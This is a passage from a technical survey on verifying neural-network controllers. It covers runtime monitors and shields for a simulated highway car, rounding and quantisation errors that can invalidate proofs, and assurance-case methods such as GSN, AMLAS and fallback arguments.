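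The last of these explains the crashes under braking. Suppose a simulator uses the speed at the start of each 0.1-second step for the whole step. A simulated car braking from 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres too far before it stops, and one braking from 10 metres per second travels 0.5 metres too far. If the faster car is behind, the simulator makes the final gap a metre too small. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the gap is 10 centimetres too small. In the researchers' tests, crashes of this kind disappeared with finer steps, but almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

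#### How often the monitor stepped in

Prebet and colleagues do not report how often the monitor or the shield overrode the network. With emergency stops, however, the network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs and the monitored network in none, so the monitor must have intervened in nearly every run. In normal traffic, the network alone never crashed, but the monitor still lowered the reward by about 5 per cent, so some of its interventions were unnecessary in hindsight. The shield avoided this loss, probably because it could hold the speed where the monitor braked.

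Mismatches between the model and the observed motion were much more common. A shield of this type normally includes a second check, which compares the two and switches the shield off if they disagree. In early experiments, this check would have disabled the shield in most states. The researchers replaced it with a weaker one that tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to widen the range of permitted speeds, because the simulator occasionally produced values below zero or above the speed limit.

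The absence of crashes is therefore a test result. Prebet and colleagues write that the monitor and the shield "provably" avoid the crashes, which is true in the dL model, but their simulator did not satisfy the model's assumptions. With no crashes in 1,000 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate under those test conditions is below 0.3 per cent. The monitor can only brake, so it could not have prevented the crashes that happened while the car was braking.

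The model is probably closer to real driving than the simulator is on two points where they differ, because real cars move continuously and real drivers make emergency stops. But nobody has tested these networks in a real car, and an icy road could make the brakes weaker than the minimum assumed in the proof.

### What an envelope costs

#### Caution

The envelope must always allow for the worst case. In the example, immediate braking requires 30 metres, and 25 of those are needed only because the following car's brakes may be weaker than the front car's. A slow reaction adds even more distance, as the difference between the table's two columns shows.

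A simpler envelope can be even more cautious. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used a standard safe-distance formula in the same case study. The formula always assumes that the car accelerates until its next decision. In the example, their program would brake at any distance up to 77.25 metres, even if the network had chosen to hold its speed. The dL envelope permits holding speed at distances down to 60 metres.

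Someone also has to find the envelope. *CESAR* (2023) presents a method that fills in the missing conditions of an envelope from a sketch of the controller, and *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) treats the task as a game against a hostile environment.

#### A safe fallback

A monitor needs a fallback command that is safe whenever the network's command is not. A car following another can brake, but a balancing robot can't simply stop its motors. The fallback must also have the effect it has in the model. In the simulator's original configuration, a monitor's command to brake could have made the car accelerate.

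An offline proof makes a fallback unnecessary, but the envelope must still contain at least one safe command in every state that satisfies the invariant. If the proof fails, the unsafe regions show where a backup is needed, just as the failed boxes in ACAS Xu showed where the stored fallback table was needed.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose a compromise between the two methods. A safety certificate is a function whose values prove that the system stays safe. Their monitor checks the certificate only for the states the machine could reach in the next moments. With 100 grid points per dimension, checking a four-dimensional state space takes 100 million points, while checking a single path through it takes about 100. The real saving is smaller because the monitor has to cover a region around the path. The monitor must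 also finish each check before the next observation and leave enough time for a fail-safe to act.

#### Correct sensing

The monitor uses the same measurements as the network, so a sensor fault can cause errors in both. If a sensor misses the car in front, as the racing car's LiDAR missed reflective walls on the track, the monitor would permit full acceleration. Smaller errors reduce the safety margin. In the example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 metre per second adds 3.4 metres to that car's calculated stopping distance.

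Engineers can add a margin for bounded errors, but not every envelope can accommodate one. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) give the example of a robot that can move towards a wall or stand still but cannot reverse. When it is almost touching the wall, any unintended forward movement causes a collision. Braking earlier only postpones the problem, but allowing the robot to reverse solves it.

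Sensor range also limits the guarantee. In the highway simulator, the car can see 200 metres ahead. At 40 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it would need 267 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that the required distance can exceed the visible one, however quickly the car reacts. Their program does nothing when no car is in view, so by the time a stationary vehicle appears, the car may already be too close to stop. The dL proof excludes this case by assuming that the car starts at a safe distance and always knows where the other car is. An engineer could restore the guarantee by limiting the speed so that the car can always stop within its sensor range. With these brakes, the limit would be about 34 metres per second, or lower once reaction time and the car's length are included.

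## Proofs in exact arithmetic and networks that run in rounded arithmetic

The proofs about the highway car, and most of those in the other cases, treat the network as a function of real numbers. A processor stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds almost every result, so the program in the car computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The difference is usually far smaller than the approximation error, but it can still invalidate a proof that has no margin. On small processors, which may store each number in 8 bits, it can be as large as the approximation error.

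### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The single-precision format has 24 bits for the whole number, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217. In single precision, therefore,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the processor rounds the intermediate result back to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. Double precision gives 1 in both cases, but it has the same problem at 2⁵³.

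Every node of a network computes a sum, usually of numbers of similar size, so the error is usually much smaller than in this example. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On a graphics processor, which adds many numbers in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact, real-valued output. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this does not guarantee practical soundness. For example, a verifier that adds the numbers above in the second order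 gets exactly 1, while a program that adds them in the first order outputs 0.

### Image classifiers that failed after a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether rounding errors can make a network contradict a verifier's result. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. For each test image, the verifier MIPVerify had reported that no change within a small range would alter the network's answer. They then searched that range for an image that the running program classified differently.

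Jia and Rinard used 32 images of each type and five implementations of the network's arithmetic, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them they found an image that contradicted the verifier's result, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. One implementation, which uses a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. They searched for these images deliberately, so the figures are not failure rates for ordinary images. The verifier's own rounding may also have contributed. They mention that other researchers had already seen MIPVerify and Reluplex give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks.

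Szász and colleagues showed that the difference can be much larger if somebody tampers with the network. They altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the machine's arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. The behaviour of other versions depended on the order of additions. They ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks, some in several configurations, and each verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

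Neither study tested a controller. A digit classifier has hundreds of inputs, but most of the controllers discussed here have between two and 21, which leaves much less room to search for a harmful combination of rounding errors. Engineers who train their own network also have little reason to suspect sabotage, so the second study matters more to a company that buys a trained network and accepts the supplier's proof as evidence of safety.

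### Storing numbers in a few bits

Many small processors have no hardware for floating point, so engineers convert the network to fixed point, a step called quantisation. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. With 6 bits after the point, every value is a multiple of 1/64. Banerjee, Lohar and Ghosh (2026), in *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations*, describe the choice of precision as a trade-off between control quality and the computing resources used.

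*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) explains that quantisation changes values in two ways. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step. Clamping replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit, and this error can be any size. In the paper's 8-bit format, for example, the largest value a node can output is 255/64, or about 3.98, so a node that should output 5 is off by more than 1.

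The Segway's network is small enough that the effect of rounding can be calculated by hand. With 6 bits after the binary point, its weight of 1.22838 becomes 1.234375, and 0.132874 becomes 0.140625. Rounding all its weights and biases this way raises the output at x₁ = x₂ = 1 from 0.9993 to 1.0156. This change of 0.016 is about as large as the approximation error of 0.015 calculated earlier for the illustrative control law. With 14 bits after the point, the change is at most 0.00015, far below the published tolerance of 0.085. Rounding the inputs and the nodes' outputs adds further error in both cases.

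The two errors add up, so a quantised network that stays within q of the trained one is within ε + q of the reference controller. Finding a q that holds for all inputs is difficult. Debbas and colleagues compared their method with an earlier tool, *QEBVerif* (2022), by Zhang, Song and Sun, on ten of the ACAS Xu networks, quantised to 6, 8 and 10 bits. Both methods calculate an interval that must contain the quantisation error for every input in a small box. The table gives the average width of that interval, in the units of the network's output.

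| Input box (each input varies by ±) | Debbas and colleagues, more precise method | *QEBVerif*, symbolic method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Real quantisation error can account for very little of the width of the bounds in the lower rows. For boxes of ±0.074, the bounds from Debbas and colleagues varied by less than 0.3 per cent between 6 and 10 bits, although the steps are 16 times finer at 10 bits. Their method bounds the two networks separately and subtracts the results. If both outputs range from 0 to 10 over a box and never differ by more than 0.1, the subtraction still gives error bounds of −10 and 10.

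Small boxes avoid this problem, but checking them all takes a long time. If each of the five inputs has a range of 1, covering the input space takes about 147 million of the smallest boxes. At the reported 94 milliseconds per box, checking one network would take about 160 days.

### Including the rounding error in the closed-loop proof

Engineers can also first decide how much rounding error the closed loop can tolerate, then choose enough bits to stay below that limit. Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this with reachability analysis. At every step, they widen the bounds on the network's output by the limit, q. For example, if the analysis has bounded a command to within 0.01 of −0.5·x and q is 0.001, the command is now bounded to within 0.011. If the plant is still safe with the wider bounds, a second tool looks for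 the number formats with the fewest bits that keep the rounding error below q.

Harikishan (2024), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors*, works through an example with a pendulum balanced on a cart. The network has four inputs, ten hidden nodes and one output. With q set to 0.00001, all four state variables must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second, or 20 control steps. The analysis proved this and gave the range of each variable. From these ranges, the second tool chose number formats of 27 to 33 bits. The output has 23 bits after the point, so its step is about 80 times smaller than q. The formats need this extra precision because errors from many operations add up and later weights multiply them.

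The result covers only one second and one narrow set of starting positions. The number formats depend on the computed ranges, so the bound on the rounding error no longer applies if somebody pushes the cart and the state leaves those ranges. The published input file mistakenly checks the upper limit of the third variable twice and never checks that of the fourth, although the computed range shows that the fourth variable stays within its limit. More seriously, the file and the thesis's text give opposite signs for the command's effect on the pendulum, and a proof with the wrong sign would apply to a different plant.

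Harikishan and colleagues tried 12 controllers. Seven were verified as safe with q = 0.001 and eight with q = 0.00001. The eighth drives an underpowered car up a hill in 95 steps. With the larger q, the computed set grew beyond the permitted range, though the car itself might not have left it. For one cruise controller with seven hidden layers, the second tool found no suitable format of up to 32 bits, because its estimate of the rounding error grows with every layer.

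#### A cruise controller for unlimited time

Teuber and colleagues, in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, combined the same idea with control envelopes, so their guarantee has no time limit. They used a cruise-control network that an earlier study had proved safe in exact arithmetic. The network has 256 ReLU nodes and more than 12,000 parameters.

Once the researchers allowed for errors, they could not use the old envelope, because it permitted states in which only full braking prevents a crash, and even a slight rounding error can make the braking weaker than that. They changed the envelope and proved the new one safe. They then showed that the network's command stays within it even if off by up to 1.0, which took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. This tolerance is roughly 1 per cent of the earlier model's maximum braking, which was about 100 in the same units.

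A tool called Daisy then generated fixed-point code with a guaranteed error of at most 1.0, using 31 or 32 bits for each number. Needing so many bits to guarantee such a loose bound suggests that the real rounding error is much smaller than the bound. For a controller that was a single short formula, the same tool needed at most 17 bits to guarantee an error below 0.25.

A second network chooses between braking, holding the speed and accelerating by giving each command a score. As with the ACAS Xu costs, small errors can change which command scores highest. If each score can be off by up to 0.01, the proof has to show that every command within 0.02 of the highest score is safe. The proof succeeded in about a minute, and the code uses 29 to 32 bits. The researchers also repeated the proofs for the two vertical collision avoidance networks that the earlier study had found safe. These networks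 needed 42 bits when every number had the same format.

### When rounding error matters

For a controller with a continuous output and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, rounding is probably the smallest of the errors discussed here. The Segway's tolerance was 8.5 per cent of the output range, and the power converter's network was off by up to 7.3 per cent. Single precision is accurate to about seven digits, so even thousands of rounded operations would normally add very little to these errors.

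Rounding matters when the proof leaves almost no margin. Double precision is accurate to about 16 digits, so even with perfect training, ordinary floating-point code could not have met the error limit of 10⁻⁴¹ that the older controller design set for the chemical reactor.

Networks that choose between commands need more care, unless both commands are safe wherever the network switches between them. In the highway example, holding the speed was safe above 60 metres. If the network switches from holding to braking at 65 metres, a rounding error there doesn't affect safety, but if it switches at exactly 60 metres, a rounding error might make the car hold its speed slightly too long.

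#### Adding a margin

The simplest remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property than the robot needs, as Teuber and colleagues did. The margin between the two properties must be larger than a proven bound on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a small margin, because an unsound verifier's error can exceed it.

Bachiri (2025), in *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*, calculates the margin from the property. For the ACAS Xu networks, the method searches for the largest disturbance that leaves a property true, and a second tool then selects a number format whose error stays below that disturbance. Each network therefore uses only as many bits as its properties require, but the method works only for properties that hold with a margin in exact arithmetic.

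#### Matching the verifier to the program

A verifier can also reproduce the program's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that tracking ranges through the layers is practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the program. The program must therefore always add in the same order, which is easier to arrange on a robot's small processor than on a graphics processor. A new compiler or software library may change the order, which would mean repeating the proof.

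Jia and Rinard describe a way to make the order of addition irrelevant. Suppose all node outputs are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁. Then every product, and so every sum of products, is a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the processor's error in the sum is at most E, and s₀·s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the result to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/64, the multiples are 1/4,096 apart, so this works as long as E is below about 0.00012.

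#### Verifying the integer network

Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number overflows. An engineer can therefore verify the quantised network itself, and the program will produce exactly the outputs in the proof, so no separate bound q is needed. If the inputs also come from a small enough grid, the engineer can verify the network by running the program on every grid point, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu.

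For larger input spaces, exact verification is harder for quantised networks than for real-valued ones. Checking a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, which means the time can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Bachiri notes that the problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-complete, a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder. Debbas and colleagues report that the exact methods are slow and scale poorly to larger networks. These methods also handle only integers or strings of bits, so Teuber and colleagues could not use them for conditions such as a braking distance, which involves the square of a real-valued speed.

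## How an assurance case argues that the remaining error is acceptable

A proved ε, such as the Segway's 8.5 per cent of the output range, doesn't by itself show that a robot is safe. Engineers have to connect the number to a hazard and show that it still holds for the program on the robot. An assurance case sets out both steps so that other people can check them.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning by which smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Engineers attach context, assumptions and justifications to the goals that depend on them.

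### From a mail delivery to a model checker's answer

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, built a tool chain that produces the solutions at the bottom of such an argument. One of their examples is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. The top requirement is that it delivers the mail. It would fail if the battery ran out away from the charging station, so the argument continues with three software requirements. They assume a battery that holds 20 units, loses one per move and gains four per charging step:

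- For each office, the probability that the robot runs out of power there is below 0.5.
- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out of power.
- There is at least one course of events in which it never gets stuck.

Under each requirement is a goal stating that model checking has verified it, and under that an empty solution. Filling the solution takes four steps:

1. An engineer picks a sentence template and fills in the names of events and variables from the robot's RoboChart model.
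2. A generator turns the sentence into a formal assertion.
3. RoboTool translates the model and starts a verification tool. PRISM handles probabilities, FDR checks sequences of events, and Isabelle handles models with real-valued parameters, which FDR can't process.
4. Another program reads the result and puts it into the assurance case, replacing any older result.

PRISM checked the first requirement once for each of the eight offices, using a model with 643,972 states. Each check took about 40 seconds, and the requirement held for every office.

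This evidence is solid, but the requirement it supports is weak. A robot stranded in one office can't run out of power in another, so the eight probabilities could each be below 0.5 and still add up to 1. The third requirement is met if just one possible course of events turns out well. A robot that nearly always ended up stranded could therefore meet all three requirements. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a complete assurance case also needs adequate claims and requirements, which their tools don't check.

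The templates can leave a similar gap. In another case study, a painting robot charges paint particles with high voltage, which could start a fire. The controller must set the voltage to zero when its power supply is switched off. After the power-off signal, the generated assertion permits only further power-off signals until the controller outputs a zero. But FDR compares only the sequences of events that can occur, so a controller that froze after the signal and never output anything would also pass. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assertion doesn't force the required event to happen, and they plan to add stricter comparisons. The printed assertion, which may contain a misprint, also moves on to a different requirement after the first power-off, so it would check the voltage setting only once.

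The other two case studies are an underwater vehicle, whose safety monitor was proved free of deadlock in Isabelle, and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. In tests, the generator's assertions always gave the same verdict as ones that experts had written by hand for the same models.

The automatic steps took less than 0.7 seconds per case study, not counting verification. Filling in a template takes an engineer 5 to 10 minutes. The template saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the assertion and one or two minutes of updating the assurance case, so there is little gain the first time. The method saves more time when the software changes, because the engineer can rerun the whole chain with the same templates.

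### Keeping the argument up to date

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) want the assurance argument to change with the robot throughout its life. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A "safety wrapper" sits between the navigation software and the motors. Above one radiation threshold, the wrapper slows the robot, and above a higher one it stops the robot until someone recovers it. In both cases the wrapper ignores operator commands.

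A proof in FDR shows that the wrapper never deadlocks and is deterministic. A PRISM model adds chance events, such as straying into a forbidden zone, to calculate quantities like the probability that the mission succeeds.

One of the PRISM properties is described as saying that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, but the published formula requires only that every mission at some point combines a warning-level reading with that mode. A robot would satisfy the formula if it reacted to the first warning and ignored the second, and would violate it if it never met any radiation. An automatic pipeline would copy the verdict into the assurance case despite this mismatch. A separate FDR assertion, which requires the right speed command after each radiation reading, expresses the intention better.

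Their plugin reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, and then rebuilds the argument with one goal for each property. The two tool chains automate different parts of the work:

| | Yan and colleagues | Abeywickrama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the formal properties | generated from filled-in templates | by hand |
| Adding PRISM results | automatic | automatic |
| Adding FDR results | automatic | by hand |
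| Adding Isabelle results | by hand | not used |

For the phases after design, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose tags that engineers attach to individual goals. A tag can name the runtime monitor that checks an assumption, set a minimum confidence such as 0.95, or estimate the cost of new evidence. If the monitor detects a violation or the confidence falls below the minimum, the goal reopens. After a software update, engineers sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence where cost and risk justify it. So far only the design phase exists. The monitors, the automatic analysis of changes and the extension to learned components are future work.

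### The claim that connects the model to the program

In Yan and colleagues' argument, one goal is that a requirement "is implemented", but the solution supporting it is a result about a RoboChart model. Neither their argument nor that of Abeywickrama and colleagues includes a claim that the robot's code behaves like the model, and neither paper gives evidence that it does. Kaur and colleagues' patterns do have a place for such a claim, within the claim that the model is a valid representation of the real system.

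For a neural controller, the missing claim has three parts. The weights on the robot must match those in the proof, which a checksum can confirm. The program must compute the same function as the verified network, apart from a bounded rounding error. The surrounding software must pass the network the right inputs in the right units and use its output as the model assumes. Tests can support this last part, or engineers can generate the code from the model and check the result. Yan and colleagues mention an older tool, AutoCert, that verifies generated source code and supplies certificates for the assurance case.

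### AMLAS: from a hazard to a requirement on the network

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York's method for learned components, has an explicit place for the claim that the remaining error is acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first version of the method. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a network that detects stop signs. AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument pattern that engineers fill in. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake.

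**Stage 1, scope.** The engineers start with a hazard of the whole vehicle, such as failing to stop at a stop sign. They derive requirements for the detector from the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the number of camera frames in which a sign appears. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, report a non-existent one in less than 1 per cent of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

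These numbers can be judged only in the context of the whole vehicle. At 30 frames per second, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software must not brake on the basis of a single detection. The 95 per cent detection rate is also less reassuring if the misses cluster, for example when a branch hides a sign in every frame.

**Stage 2, requirements for the network.** Machine learning engineers need a quantity that they can measure on a set of images. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and location errors. The network must reach 0.90 (the performance requirement), including in rain, fog and glare and with damaged or partly hidden signs (the robustness requirement). A separate goal in the argument is to show that these requirements capture those from stage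 1, which experts can support by review or simulation. The example needs such support because a score of 0.90 doesn't obviously guarantee detection in 95 per cent of frames.

Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, if the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, the engineers must remove signs that don't exist in Britain. They also set aside verification data that the developers never see.

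**Stage 4, learning.** The developers record why they chose a type of network, a training method and one candidate over the others.

In stage 5, verification, people independent of the developers test the network on difficult cases and, where possible, prove properties of it. Goal G5.8 is that the formal model sufficiently represents the learned network and its operating environment. The pattern supports this goal with a written justification, so the engineers still have to find the technical reasons why the model is sufficient.

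In **stage 6, deployment**, the engineers check that the network still meets its requirements on the vehicle's hardware. In the example, the vehicle's software stores the weights at lower precision, so they repeat the verification there. They also plan monitoring. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, staff noticed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, and the developers had to return to stage 1.

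#### Where ε belongs

The symbol ϵ in the stop-sign example measures the amount of fog in an image, so approximation error would need its own requirement. The table applies the stages to a network that imitates a control law, a case that Paterson and colleagues don't discuss.

| Stage | What the engineers would establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | how far the robot may stray before it causes harm |
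| 2. Requirements | for every input in a stated range, the command is within ε of the control law's |
| 3. Data | examples from the whole range, including rare states |
| 4. Learning | why this network was chosen |
| 5. Verification | a proof that the network meets ε |
| 6. Deployment | a bound on the rounding error, and a monitor for inputs outside the range |

The verification engineer shows in stage 5 that the network stays within ε. The control and safety engineers have to establish in stage 2 whether ε is small enough, using a plant model or experiments on the robot. Otherwise the argument can easily become circular, because a team could train a network, find the smallest ε that the solver can prove, and enter that value as the requirement. The network would then be certain to pass, even if the robot were unsafe.

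AMLAS is fairly well suited to a network that imitates a control law, because it is primarily designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. Other teams have applied it to a wildfire alarm and to a system trained by reinforcement learning to recommend drug doses for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise safety metrics as an open question. Choosing them is easier for a control law, because the error in each command is a number. AMLAS covers only the learned component. York's guidance for whole systems, called SACE, has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation.

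### A learned function that made the argument easier

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues worked with engineers from Porsche on an assurance case for a simpler learned component. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a classifier uses the recordings to detect whether the road is dry. The chassis control then uses the result to adapt, for example, the suspension or the spoiler.

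In an earlier version, the chassis control limited the influence of the classifier's answer so strictly that normal quality management was enough. The engineers then wanted to loosen the limits to get more benefit from the classifier. The classifier must not report "dry" when the road isn't dry, and loosening the limits raised this requirement to level B on the A-to-D scale of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

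Reporting a dry road as "not dry" only makes the car more cautious than necessary. The engineers could therefore design the classifier to report "not dry" whenever it was in doubt, and to combine recordings from several microphones and several moments before reporting "dry".

The choice of algorithm also helped. The classifier converts each sound into a list of features, which is a point in a many-dimensional space. Training produces a typical point, or prototype, for a dry road. The classifier reports "dry" only if the new sound's point lies within a certain distance of this prototype.

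This rule limits the effect of small disturbances. Suppose the threshold is a distance of 1.0, and the sound of a wet road lies at 1.3. By the triangle inequality, a disturbance must move the point by at least 0.3 before the classifier can report "dry". For a neural network, engineers have to calculate such a limit from the weights. The classifier's engineers could also inspect the prototype to check that it resembled the sound of a dry road. Burton and colleagues report that these properties substantially reduced the number of field tests.

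With a single prototype, the classifier performs poorly on entirely new road surfaces. It also shifts the prototype according to driving conditions, which in some situations moved the prototype towards the sounds of wet roads. The limit in the example holds only while the prototype stays in place. The engineers recorded these weaknesses in the assurance case and proposed that the classifier should estimate its own uncertainty and detect unfamiliar sounds.

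They could not test every combination of tyre, road surface and other influences on the sound, so experts decided which ones mattered. For tyre dimensions, they tested only the smallest and largest. They then checked the experts' assumptions in field tests. Burton and colleagues call the result convincing, but they recommend an outside review and leave open how low the error rate has to be and when testing may stop.

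### Three ways to treat the remaining doubt

Researchers disagree about how to answer Burton and colleagues' open question. Some want a failure probability for the whole system. Others prefer to list the reasons for doubt and answer each one, or to add a fallback that reduces the harm if the network fails.

#### A failure probability

With a number, a regulator can set a limit and compare designs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that calculates such a number from proofs, tests and manufacturers' guarantees. In its example, a car with an emergency brake must keep a minimum distance from the car in front in a required percentage of cases, with a stated confidence. The car has three distance sensors, and its software uses the median of their values. The maker of the radar guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the maker of the laser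 sensor does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee.

The median of the three values is within a given error of the true distance if any two of them are. Vin and colleagues can therefore prove that the median is accurate when both guarantees apply, and run all their simulated tests under the other conditions. For example, if both guarantees apply in 70 per cent of encounters, the rest of the braking system is proved correct, and tests show that at most 1 per cent of the remaining encounters end too close, then at most 0.3 per cent of all encounters do. With the same amount of computation, they obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system at once.

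The main objection is that the number covers only what somebody has modelled. It depends on a program that describes traffic and weather, and on guarantees that the engineers assume to hold. A calculation made before the racing car crashed would have left out reflective walls. Some doubts about a neural controller also have no natural frequency, such as the doubt about whether a hand translation between two proof tools contains a mistake that affects the result. Nobody can say how often that happens.

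Abeywickrama and colleagues list three methods for scoring confidence in a claim. Bayesian networks update the probability that the claim is true as evidence arrives. Dempster–Shafer theory also assigns a separate share of belief to "don't know". Baconian scores count how many of the known doubts the engineers have eliminated, for example nine out of ten. This avoids invented probabilities, but it weighs every doubt equally, and the tenth may matter more than the other nine together.

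#### A list of answered doubts

A qualitative argument is better suited than a numerical one to the question of whether the model is right. An engineer lists the known defeaters of each claim, meaning the reasons to doubt it. For each defeater, the engineer removes it with evidence, restricts the claim, or openly accepts the risk. A reviewer can then disagree with a particular step, which is hard to do with a single percentage. The 120-element aviation assurance case for ACAS Xu used defeaters this way.

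However, this method doesn't show when the argument is good enough. Two reviewers can read the same list and reach opposite conclusions, and the method gives them no limit to check the system against. The list also contains only the doubts that somebody thought of, so it can miss a hazard such as a reflective wall, just as the calculated probability can.

#### A fallback

If a system has a simple, well-tested fallback, engineers don't need to know the network's failure rate as precisely. The nuclear robot's safety wrapper, the answer "not dry" and the highway car's monitor all work on this principle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide an argument template for systems in which a safety monitor supervises a learned component.

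The network's failure rate still matters. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If the network gave dangerous commands ten times as often, the rate getting through would also rise tenfold. If the network and monitor use the same faulty sensor, their failures aren't independent, and the true rate is much higher than this calculation gives.

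Some robots also lack a simple safe state. The nuclear robot stops where the radiation is highest, and somebody has to recover it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects mines without satellite navigation. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land without hitting the walls or starting a fire. This fallback is itself an autonomous flight, so it needs its own assurance case.

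A fallback is the strongest of the three options when the robot can stop safely and the monitor has its own sensor. Otherwise, a failure probability works best for sources of uncertainty that engineers can sample many times, such as sensor noise, and a list of defeaters works best for doubts about the model itself. Most real arguments will need some of each.

### An example: a proved ε and an unproved plant model

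A hypothetical cart drives between warehouse shelves with 10 centimetres of free space on each side. At every step it measures its offset x from the centre line, and its neural network issues a steering command u. In the plant model, the next offset is x + u. The reference controller is u = −0.5·x, which halves the offset at each step. A solver has proved that the network's command is within ε = 1 centimetre of the reference controller's for all measured offsets between −12 and 12 centimetres.

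The real cart doesn't follow the model exactly. Let m be the largest difference between its next offset and the one that the model predicts. If the cart is at most 10 centimetres from the centre line, then after the next step it is at most

0.5 · 10 + ε + m = 6 + m centimetres away.

It therefore stays within the 10 centimetres for ever, as long as m is at most 4. The argument has one main goal and three supporting ones:

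- **G1:** On dry, level floors and with the permitted loads, the cart never touches a shelf.
- **G2:** In the model, the offset never exceeds 10 centimetres if ε is at most 1 and m is at most 4. The evidence is the calculation above.
- **G3:** The deployed network stays within 1 centimetre of the control law. The evidence is the solver's result, a checksum of the weights and a bound on the rounding error, which must fit within the same centimetre.
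- **G4:** On the real cart, m is at most 4 centimetres. The evidence is a series of measurements.

G4 is the weak point. Suppose the engineers make 100 test runs and the difference never exceeds 1.5 centimetres. Since no run exceeded the limit of 4 centimetres, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all runs would. For a cart that makes 200 runs a day, this still allows almost six runs a day over the limit. The large gap between 1.5 and 4 centimetres suggests that the true rate is much lower, but that is a judgement about how the cart behaves that the statistics alone don't support.

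The measurements also need to come from an instrument independent of the cart's own sensor, such as a ceiling camera. If the sensor is off by 2 centimetres, the control law steers the cart 1 centimetre too far to one side, and that centimetre counts towards m. The sensor's own data would not show this error.

The engineers then look for defeaters. G4 holds unless the floor is wet, a tyre is worn, or the load sits to one side. G1 excludes wet floors, so the engineers must show that the cart won't drive on them. They can repeat the tests with worn tyres and off-centre loads.

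They could also add a separate scanner that stops the cart when a shelf is less than 3 centimetres away. The argument would then depend on the claim that the cart always stops within 3 centimetres of sideways movement, instead of on G4. A wet floor could undermine that claim too, because it makes steering and braking less reliable.

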